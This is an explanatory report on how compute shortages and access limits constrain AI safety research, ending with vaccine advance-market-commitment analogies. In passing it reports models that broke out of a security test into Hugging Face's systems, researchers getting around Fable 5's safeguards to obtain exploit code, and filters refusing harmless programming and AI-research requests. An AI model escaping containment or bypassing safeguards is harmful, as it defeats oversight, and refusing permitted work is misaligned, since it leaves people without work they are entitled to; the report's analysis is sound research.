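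When OpenAI's image generator went viral in March 2025, the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to keep the product running, one of its executives said in an interview quoted by Gizmodo. A year later, its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it would not have enough compute even for those. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on decisions about compute, according to Observer's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar and Anthropic’s Krishna Rao Are Racing For Compute* (2026).

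Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was passing up projects for lack of compute. She spends much of her time looking for spare capacity at the last minute. Exame's *OpenAI recusa projetos por falta de capacidade computacional em 2026* (2026) reports that she said in April 2026 that there is no revenue without compute.

In a later interview with Friar, a podcast host estimated that one gigawatt of computing capacity brings OpenAI about $10 billion a year in revenue. Friar did not dispute the figure, according to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. At that rate, setting aside 100 megawatts for safety research would cost the company about $1 billion a year in sales. The estimate is an average, and OpenAI would lose those sales only if customers were waiting to use the capacity.

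In September, Friar said that computing equipment she had bought a year earlier would now sell for three to five times what she paid, according to 赵 in *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*. Rental prices suggest a smaller increase, and she was defending OpenAI's spending. But if she is even partly right, a promise of compute, like a gift of credits, becomes much more expensive to keep during a shortage.

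Safety research loses out under these conditions even if nobody in management is against it. Customers pay for their requests, and a training run should lead to a product the company can sell. The benefits of safety research may come years later and go largely to people outside the company. OpenAI had even planned to share the Superalignment team's results with its competitors. A manager who ranks projects by expected revenue will therefore put most of this work near the bottom.

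Researchers in other fields also have trouble getting GPUs, even at Nvidia, which designs them. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, said his teams' main complaint was that they wanted more GPUs (Goldman, 2026, *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*). When he asks for them, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, may reply, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." An outside pool that pays in advance would be a customer, so it could have a better chance of getting GPUs than the developer's own staff.

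Catanzaro's team got more support for Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, once colleagues saw how much it mattered to the business. "This isn't a science project," he told Goldman. Safety researchers can make a similar argument when their work helps a company release a model, but it is much harder to make for research on systems that don't exist yet, which was the Superalignment team's job.

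### The case against a quota for one team

OpenAI's leaders wanted to organise safety work differently. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote that this work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and they put more emphasis on models then in development. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them separate.

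If the people who train a model also make it refuse dangerous requests, much of the compute spent on safety appears in the training budget. A compute quota for one safety team would not count that compute, and might encourage everyone else to treat safety as that team's job. Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, and they concede that no definition will sort every activity correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as something else.

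This argument supports measuring safety compute across the whole company, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI announced a 20 percent commitment alongside a new team and then refused that team's requests. Testing current models also doesn't replace research on future ones. Holmes thought the reorganisation might work, but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

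### Disclosures in 2026

Anthropic published figures for its safety compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). In a sample week, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety, as did 12 percent of the compute used for research that AI systems carried out, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. The week was 13 to 20 July, and safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

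These are shares of Anthropic's research compute, not its total compute. The company has told investors that most of its compute goes to research and development. If that was true in July, safety research took between 3 and 6 percent of the total. The distinction is easy to miss, as it was in 2023. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same figures as 6 to 12 percent of computing resources, spent on "safety monitoring".

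Even 3 percent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet's size. That is roughly 400 times the capacity of the Center for AI Safety's cluster. But the 3 percent figure comes from only one week, and Anthropic did the counting itself. It plans to publish the measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check them.

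Separately, OpenAI said in August 2026 that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute that work required, and that it would not bill customers for this, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI introduced the system after models in a security test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts code and AI models.

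The 20 percent figure matches the 2023 pledge only by coincidence. If the monitoring covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing work, it would add 2 percent to the company's total compute use, and none of that would necessarily go to research. Still, the monitoring suggests that a developer will devote a lot of compute to safety when it needs the safeguards to continue training.

Outsiders can estimate some of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that developers use for research and development and for running models. These estimates can't show whether a safety team got its share, because safety research is part of research and development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report their compute by use, with safety research as a separate category,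 and that independent auditors check the reports. If OpenAI had published such reports from 2023, the senators could have asked why the safety figure was so low, instead of whether the company still planned to keep its promise.

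## Outside researchers' access to restricted models in 2026

Researchers outside OpenAI would have needed permission to use its models even if the company had delivered all the compute it promised its safety team. For most released models, researchers get permission by opening an API account and paying for use. In 2026 this was no longer enough for some of the strongest models. Anthropic limited one model to organisations it had chosen, and in June an order from the American government led the company to switch off two others for all its customers.

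### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Criminals could have used the same ability, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

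Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens. One of Tice and colleagues' training runs cost about $40,000, which would buy 320 million output tokens. Many safety groups could have afforded a useful amount, but the programme was by invitation.

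In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but that was not enough to be selected. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners all had code that could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A safety institute would not meet this criterion, however good its security, because few people depend on its software. However, Anthropic named "safety testers" among the groups it wanted to prioritise in later expansions.

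In October Anthropic opened a larger programme that includes its most capable models and has three levels of access. Security professionals can now apply for the level that suits their work instead of waiting for an invitation, and Glasswing's members are moving into one of the three levels. But the programme is for people who defend computer systems, so a researcher who studies whether models deceive their users doesn't obviously qualify.

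### The export control order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a government order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on Anthropic's staff and those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

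The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but most of the models it tested were public, so others can check this claim.

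The government first relaxed the order on 26 June. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

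The same day, OpenAI said it would initially release its new GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration had requested this. Two of the leading developers were therefore restricting their newest models at the same time and for the same reason, so a purchasing pool could not simply have switched from one to the other.

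The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 remained restricted. Anthropic had restored it to a set of American organisations and was still talking to the government about the other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. The public had been without Fable 5 for about 12 working days. A safety group with a prepaid contract would have wanted a term specifying who bore that loss.

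Fable 5 also came back with a stricter filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set the model's filters to reject many requests that were probably safe so they would catch nearly all the dangerous ones.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models, help from its technical staff and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It did not say how much compute it would provide or for how long. The promise covers government partners, so outside researchers would benefit only if an agency chose to work with them.

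### What evaluators receive

Developers give some outside groups access to models before public release so that they can look for dangerous abilities. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some of these testers now get days with a new model, down from weeks. Several teams often share one endpoint (the address that receives their requests) with a single rate limit, so they reach the limit quickly and can't finish large tests before the release.

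Short periods and shared limits make each other worse. Suppose an endpoint can handle 3,000 test runs in 20 working days. If five teams share it equally for five days, each gets 150 runs. If the model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, a team has a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once in 3,000 runs, but a 14 percent chance in 150.

Companies that use a restricted model to protect their own systems can get much better terms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, said it had "early, unbounded access" to the latest frontier models, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had trouble measuring Mythos Preview because its tests become unreliable for tasks that take people more than about 16 hours, and the model had reached that range. More access would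 not have fixed this by itself, because METR first had to write longer tasks.

New tests can be expensive too. Axios reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular security test, based on unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have had to bid against hostile governments.

Safeguards interfere with research even after a model's release. When Fable 5's filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, so researchers who don't separate the two models' answers will measure a mixture of both. On one test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, but only 17.6 percent of those on which the filters brought in Opus, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The combined score was 22.0 percent, which implies that the filters affected about 15 percent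 of the tasks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the filters cut Fable 5's accuracy from 93 to 56 percent.

Outside safety researchers had similar trouble in their daily work that summer. Some found that Fable 5 refused to help with experiments on how small models learn, while others did comparable work without refusals. Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable 5 without the strict filters on AI research. OpenAI, by contrast, gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 without such restrictions for a pre-release test.

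How much these restrictions matter depends on what the researcher wants the model for. Someone who uses it as a research assistant mainly needs a high rate limit and few mistaken refusals, but someone who studies the model itself may need to inspect its internal workings or retrain it, which a developer has more reason to refuse.

### What the EU Code of Practice expects

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice sets out what outside evaluators should get. Developers can voluntarily follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The rules behind the code become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

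The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code normally requires developers of the most advanced models to have independent outside evaluators test them. Evaluators should get enough compute and engineering support, access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, for most tests, at least 20 business days. After a model goes on the market, its developer should give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing them. The developer may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for what they publish, as long as they follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

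The code often uses words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" without defining them. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three access levels (AL) to make these terms more precise. Each level in the table includes everything in the one above it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, training checkpoints, versions without safeguards | topics in the training data, main instructions to the model, list and performance of safeguards | at least 20 business days |
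| AL2 | retraining on the evaluator's data, probabilities of each possible next token, responses of safety filters | detailed methods of the developer's own tests | at least 20 business days |
| AL3 | full view of internal calculations, full access to safety filters | detailed contents of training data, complete internal test reports | more than 20 business days |

The paper treats AL1 as the minimum under the code. The testers who spoke to Axios were getting at least less time than AL1 specifies. This was not unusual, since Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Højmark and colleagues' study of o3 would have needed AL2, because the researchers retrained the checkpoints.

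The paper argues that developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. AL2 would also partly make up for a short test period, because evaluators who can see how likely the model is to give a certain answer don't have to ask the same question thousands of times and count how often that answer appears.

The code has some large gaps, though. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The code covers tests for serious risks and can't easily be read as giving researchers a right to use the model for other safety research. Because it is not a contract with the researchers, a group that a developer turns away can complain to the EU's AI Office but has no contractual right to access that it could enforce.

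### Why developers refuse

Developers have four main reasons to refuse outside researchers, and money helps with some much more than others.

| Reason | Example | Can money remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | several teams share one rate limit | mostly, if the developer is willing to sell |
| Security | thieves steal an evaluator's access key | partly |
| Commercial interest | rivals could learn how the model works | rarely |
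| Government order | the controls of June 2026 | no |

Capacity is the easiest part of access to buy, because a pool that pays the full price removes much of the developer's reason to limit access. The developer's staff also have to set up accounts, supervise the tests and answer questions, and a pool could pay for one person to do this for all its members. Money helps less just before a release, when the engineers who know the model are busy finishing it.

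Outside testing carries real security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which lists seven such risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and accounts that keep working after the test ends. Google supported the project and developers took part, so the paper probably represents developers' worries well.

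In March 2026 thieves stole one of METR's API keys from a researcher's server after a fault switched off the login check. They used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). A developer had given METR the credits for free, so no large bill alerted anyone, and there was no way to set a spending limit on the key. In May other attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, searched METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information. It has since hired a head of security and started monitoring its keys for unusual use.

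A pool could pay for one well-protected system and let ten small groups work inside it. This would be cheaper than protecting ten separate systems and easier for a developer to inspect. But it would also put all the groups' access keys in one place, so a single break-in could do more damage.

Developers' commercial objections are harder to overcome. A competitor can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, and someone with AL2 access may be able to work out parts of the model's design. An evaluator might also find something embarrassing or delay a release. Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion by June, so no pool could pay enough to make up for a serious loss. Confidentiality terms and limits on what researchers may do with the model's answers would probably reassure a developer more than a higher price. Developers also have some commercial reasons to grant access, since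 a favorable report from an independent evaluator can reassure customers and regulators.

The government's order in June applied only to foreigners, and no payment could have lifted it. A pool of American citizens who had proved their nationality in advance would therefore have had a better case for keeping access. But such a pool would have to exclude many safety researchers, including most of those in Britain.

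Outsiders often find it hard to tell a developer's real reason for restricting a model. A developer worried about competitors can cite security, and outsiders have little evidence to dispute it. Some researchers suspected that Fable 5's filters on AI research were mainly meant to hold back competitors.

### A single negotiator

Cleo Nardo, an AI safety researcher, thinks outside researchers should have nearly the same models as developers' staff. Nardo considers the gap small enough if switching to the staff's models would speed up the outside researchers' work by less than 20 percent. In the most important months of AI development, Nardo thinks, the best internal models might speed up work 2 to 60 times as much as the best public ones. The top of that range depends on forecasts of extremely fast progress.

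One of Nardo's proposals is an organisation that would negotiate with developers on behalf of many research groups. It would know each developer's rules and whom to ask, and it could hire security consultants for groups that needed them. Nardo believes every special arrangement currently requires its own negotiation, and a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if AI is advancing quickly.

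A joint negotiator would clearly save work, but it might not have much bargaining power. Buying a lot of API access may give it little leverage over a developer that is already short of compute. If it threatens that no evaluator will test the next model, the developer can report under the EU code that it searched for evaluators and found none. The developer would then have to account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment, but the code would not stop the release for that reason alone.

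The negotiator would also have to decide whether to accept an offer that admitted seven of the group's ten members but rejected the three most critical of the developer. Accepting would let most members start work sooner, but members would also learn to be careful about what they publish.

Nardo thinks the idea is good but may be premature. The organisation would need very capable staff who could be doing other valuable work, and research groups may already have better contacts inside the developers than a new negotiator would.

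Nardo also wants developers to publish their rules for outside access. Researchers could then see what to change before they applied, and a developer could not quietly become stricter. But a company might choose rules that are easy to defend in public, and it is much easier to explain why a power company should have a model that finds security flaws than why a small group working on the philosophy of AI should have one. The EU code already calls for published criteria for some evaluators, and Anthropic's October programme shows that a developer can set up an application process for a whole profession.

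Nardo's first choice is to persuade developers' employees directly while also making the case to policymakers. But Nardo doesn't think any of the proposals is great, mainly because few would last if a developer changed its mind. Preparing for a developer's objections in advance may not work either. A research group might reasonably have spent its money on security in early 2026, but Glasswing chose partners for the importance of their software, and in June access depended on nationality.

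### Depending on goodwill

Persuasion works best for researchers whom developers like. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies share unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short test periods and limited API access to this.

Free access makes the dependence worse, because the developer can stop giving it without breaking a contract. METR's stolen credits were a gift from a company whose industry it evaluates. METR may well be as critical as it would be if it paid, but outsiders can't easily check this, and a small group with no other source of access would have more to lose. A charity that paid for API access would remove part of the problem, but the developer would still decide who could use its unreleased models.

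The EU code's ban on retaliation helps, but it may not stop a developer from quietly choosing a friendlier evaluator next time. Published selection criteria would make that easier to notice.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, has suggested that some outsiders work inside developers almost like employees, with access to the same models but no shares in the company. Bank regulators have similar arrangements. Having the researchers use the developer's own computers would address many of the security objections. Nardo estimates that outsiders could make up at most about 5 percent of a company's workforce, or 250 people at a company of 5,000. They would probably have to sign strict confidentiality agreements, and each could work inside only one developer.

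### Compute and data centres in exchange for access

Researchers could also offer developers compute in exchange for access. Nardo suggests that outside researchers buy a data centre and rent it only to a developer that gives them its best models. Nardo expects this arrangement to last longer than the other proposals, because the researchers could take their compute elsewhere if the developer broke the deal. The researchers might have to own the GPUs, since a cloud company could break a rental contract.

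Suppose a pool owns 10,000 GPUs that it could rent out at $5 an hour each, or $438 million a year in total. If it gives a developer a 10 percent discount in return for model access, it is paying about $44 million a year for that access. The GPUs are a better offer than the same amount in cash only when the developer can't easily rent others, as in spring 2026, when Anthropic took over a rival's entire data centre. The pool's members also can't run experiments on GPUs that the developer is using.

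Nardo's example figure of $1 billion equals only about nine days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A developer might still want the capacity that money would buy in a shortage, but it would be unlikely to give up much control for it. Nardo's other doubts are the cost, the work of running a data centre and the possibility that a government will forbid the developer to share its models at all.

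Governments can offer AI companies more than charities can. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), Anton Leicht proposed that American allies offer cheap or guaranteed energy to American companies that build data centres on their territory. In return, the companies would sign contracts guaranteeing the host country access to frontier models. If a company broke the agreement, the host could cut off its power, leaving it with an expensive data centre it could not use.

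This threat is stronger than any a research pool could make, but it could penalise a business that had kept its side of the deal, because the company that owns the data centre may not be the one that develops the model. If the host cut the power, it would also lose jobs and computing capacity, and it might still not get the model. The host would therefore want to be able to gradually reduce the power or raise its price.

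Leicht also expected the American government to restrict access for its own strategic reasons, but he thought lobbying by companies with large investments abroad would make such restrictions harder to impose. The June order came a few weeks later. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed the same day, and users in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. The company got the controls lifted in less than three weeks, so lobbying may shorten a restriction even if it can't prevent one.

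A host government could reserve part of its guaranteed access for safety researchers, much as Britain reserves compute for its institute. The government could then argue for the researchers if a developer failed to deliver the promised access. Leicht's proposal would also increase the supply of compute.

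## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment, which paid for new capacity

Buyers can also try to increase supply by promising money in advance. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was too expensive for poor countries and designed for the strains common in rich ones. Two drug companies, GSK and Pfizer, soon had better versions ready, so the main task was to get enough doses made.

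### How the commitment worked

Italy pledged $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. The World Bank held the money. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in low-income countries, ran the programme, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, signed the contracts.

Gavi set a target of 200 million doses a year for 73 countries. UNICEF then invited companies to promise a yearly quantity for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised *X* million doses a year received *X*/200 of the $1.5 billion, or $7.5 million for each million annual doses. It collected its share as an extra $3.50 a dose on early deliveries, for a total of $7.00 a dose. Once its share ran out, it had to keep supplying at the lower "tail price", which Gavi paid from its other funds, with contributions from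 the countries.

In March 2010, for example, GSK promised to supply 30 million doses a year. That entitled it to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, which covered the extra payment on about 64 million of the contract's 300 million doses. If the tail price had stayed at $3.50, the average price over the whole contract would have been $4.25 a dose, but GSK cut it to $3.05 from 2017.

The contracts committed the companies much more than the buyers. Gavi guaranteed to buy only 20 percent of a year's quantity in the first year, 15 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. For GSK's first contract, that was 13.5 million doses out of 300 million. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) reports that manufacturers considered this guarantee irrelevant. In 2013 Gavi guaranteed to buy 80 percent of Pfizer's contracted quantities for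 three years, and Pfizer cut its price from $3.50 to $3.40 and then $3.30.

Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists all the contracts.

| Signed | Company | Doses a year | Full supply from | Initial tail price | Share of fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 million | 2012 | $3.50 | $225 million |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | 2013 | $3.50 | $225 million |
| December 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | 2014 | $3.50 | $135 million each |
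| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | 2015 | $3.40 | $180 million |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | 2016 | $3.40 | $195 million |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | 2018 | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | 2020 | $2.00 | $75 million |

Together the companies promised 175 million doses a year and 1.75 billion in all.

### Deliveries and shortages

The companies also agreed to supply smaller quantities while they built up production. The table compares the doses due each year with those shipped, according to Boston Consulting Group. The 2015 figure for shipments is partly a forecast.

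| Millions of doses | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | 6 | 29 | 67 | 80 | 115 | 140 |
| Shipped | 3 | 28 | 48 | 68 | 107 | 119 |

From 2012 to 2014, shortages of up to 29 million doses delayed the vaccine's introduction in an estimated 23 countries. Up to 26 million children were born without access to it. The gap in 2015 arose instead because countries wanted fewer doses than Gavi had forecast.

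Much of the early shortage arose because the vaccine is very hard to make, and Pfizer took five years to produce enough. But UNICEF also made the shortage worse by holding back part of the expected demand for a third supplier, which would increase competition. GSK and Pfizer said they could not justify building more capacity than UNICEF's contracts covered. The third supplier, the Serum Institute, did not arrive until 2020, about five years later than planned and too late to ease the shortage.

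Forecasts were too low at first, so early contracts were too small for the demand that followed. Later forecasts were too high, partly because India and Indonesia adopted the vaccine more slowly than Gavi had expected, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*. Countries also tended to request more than they needed, and in some years they bought up to 20 percent less than they had estimated. The companies' production planners began to adjust the forecasts downward. Research groups would probably also request too much from a compute pool if they faced no penalty for overestimating their needs.

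Supply grew quickly, to about 150 million doses a year by 2017, but it is harder to say how much of the capacity the commitment paid for. GSK spent $510 million on a plant in Singapore that makes several vaccines, but it had decided to build the plant in 2004, a year before anyone announced plans for the commitment. Pfizer invested $200 million in an Irish plant in 2011 and said the commitment's orders had prompted the investment. The final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), puts the two companies' investment in capacity at about $500 million, a figure that cannot include the full cost of the Singapore plant. The evaluators concluded that the companies had planned at least part of this investment before the commitment began.

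A comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, suggests a larger effect. Gavi bought the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, found that coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. Rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages. But the two vaccines differed in other ways, and by 2015 Gavi had put more than $1.1 billion from its other funds into the pneumococcal vaccine. The commitment very likely paid for some new capacity, but nobody can give a reliable figure.

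### The dispute over price

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thought the donors had paid too much. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that 82 percent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, whose prices fell by only about 15 percent in a decade. The designers had little information about the companies' costs, and countries that outgrew Gavi's support might not be able to afford even the tail price. When the Serum Institute joined, it charged $2.00, 43 percent less than the original $3.50.

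Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design the commitment, replied that the offer should be judged against the lowest price a company would accept, not against manufacturing cost. That price could be much higher, because a company also had to recover the cost of its factory and might fear that richer countries would demand the same discount. Donors did not know the lowest acceptable price, and offering too little could leave children without a vaccine. Kremer and colleagues calculated that $3.50 was a better offer than $2.00 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse. The exact percentage depends on how else the donors could have used the savings.

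They also conceded that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed in the programme when the price fell to $2.90. MSF is therefore probably right that the donors overpaid, but that was much easier to see in 2020 than in 2009. A compute pool has less reason to overpay for fear that a supplier will refuse, because it can find out roughly what other customers pay for the same GPUs.

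### Why companies build too little

After a company has built a factory to supply poor countries, an aid agency can bargain the price down towards the cost of making one more dose. The company would rather accept that price than leave the factory idle, but it then can't recover the cost of construction. A company that expects this builds a smaller factory or none. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) based the first formal model of advance market commitments on it in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*.

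In their model, *c* is the cost of making a dose and *k* is the yearly cost of financing enough capacity to make one dose a year. *P*(*Q*) is what the donor would pay for one more dose when it already gets *Q* a year. Once the factory exists, the two sides bargain over the gain from each extra dose, *P*(*Q*) − *c*, and the company gets a share *b* of it. But the company has paid all of *k*, so it expands only until *b*(*P*(*Q*) − *c*) = *k*. Rearranged, this is

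*P*(*Q*) = *c* + *k*/*b*.

A single owner of both sides would expand capacity until *P*(*Q*) = *c* + *k*. The weaker the company's bargaining position, the more the cost of capacity discourages it from building.

Suppose *c* is $0.50 and *k* is $1.50. The donor would pay $5 for the first dose each year, and 2 cents less per dose for each additional million. Capacity for 150 million doses would maximize the two sides' combined gains. A company that expects to get half the gains treats the $1.50 as $3.00 and builds capacity for 75 million doses, while one that expects a quarter builds none.

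A simple subsidy per dose may not give a company a reason to build a bigger factory. If one company could claim the whole $1.5 billion at $3.50 a dose, the fund would cover about 429 million doses. A factory that made 50 million a year would use up the fund in almost nine years, and one that made 100 million would do so in a little over four. If the fund earns interest in the meantime, the company gets the same value from the subsidy either way.

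The *X*/200 rule removes this problem because a company that promises more supply gets a larger share of the fund. In the example, the best commitment of this kind for the donor is worth 50 cents a dose to the company and raises capacity to 100 million. A higher subsidy would add more capacity, but the donor would also have to pay it on every dose the company would have made anyway.

An all-or-nothing contract, which pays only if the company supplies 150 million doses a year, would get all 150 million. But the donor needs to know the company's costs to write one, and the experts who designed the pneumococcal commitment could not determine these even after many interviews. Paying for doses is also safer than paying for a factory, which the company could build badly or sell after collecting the money.

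A subsidy for a product that does not exist yet has to be larger, because it must also cover research. Donors also can't specify such a product precisely, so Kremer and colleagues want the countries that use it to pay a small part of the price, as a test of whether it is any good. The pneumococcal vaccines were already in late trials, so a prize for invention would mostly have rewarded work the companies had already done. An industry executive told Pharmaceutical Executive that a commitment might make his company rethink its manufacturing, but the magazine did not expect it to speed up the trials.

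GPU-hours on next year's clusters are also close to production. Buyers know how fast Nvidia's current chips are, but not how many a seller will install. A pool that wants more supply should therefore tie its money to additional capacity.

### Capacity in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the COVID-19 pandemic, an earlier dose was worth far more than a later one. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) says that "Capacity equals speed", since a country with twice the capacity can vaccinate the same number of people in half the time. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) argues that drug companies were unlikely to build as much capacity as society needed, or to build it as fast. Political pressure kept prices between about $4 and $60 for a full course, a tiny fraction of its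 value to society. Companies also got the same price whether they delivered in a month or a year.

If a contract specifies a number of doses but no delivery date, the seller can serve that buyer last. An order can also delay other buyers. BloombergQuint's *World Can Have Covid Boosters and Its First Doses, Too* explains that when rich countries ordered boosters from existing factories, poorer countries had to wait longer for first doses. In most markets, strong demand raises prices, which leads sellers to expand, but vaccine prices did not rise enough for that.

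A buyer can instead help pay for the factory and accept most of the risk that the vaccine fails, in return for the right to buy doses at close to cost. Governments tried several kinds of advance contract. Gavi reused the name "advance market commitment" for part of COVAX, its pooled buyer for COVID-19 vaccines.

### New supply and displaced supply

The same distinction applies to GPUs. Suppose sellers would supply *S* GPU-hours in total without the pool. The pool buys *q* hours, and a fraction *a* of them comes from capacity that would not otherwise exist. Total supply rises to *S* + *aq*. After the pool takes its *q* hours, other buyers are left with

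*S* + *aq* − *q* = *S* − (1 − *a*)*q*.

The purchase has therefore added *aq* hours to the supply and taken (1 − *a*)*q* from other buyers.

If *q* is 100 and *a* is 0.3, the pool gets 100 hours, of which 30 are new and 70 would have gone to someone else. If *a* is 0, all 100 hours would have gone to someone else. At $2.40 an hour, the pool pays $240 in both cases, so each new hour costs $8 when *a* is 0.3.

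A safety funder may be happy to go ahead even if the pool takes 70 hours from a shopping chatbot. But if those hours come from safety researchers outside the pool, the field gains only 30 hours.

For an ordinary purchase in an open market, *a* depends on how sellers and other buyers respond when the purchase pushes up the price. If a 1 percent price increase makes sellers supply *e* percent more and other buyers take *d* percent less, then *a* = *e*/(*e* + *d*). Sellers can't install new machines within the first few weeks, so *e* and *a* are both close to zero then, but an order placed two years ahead gives sellers time to respond.

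### Chips and data centres

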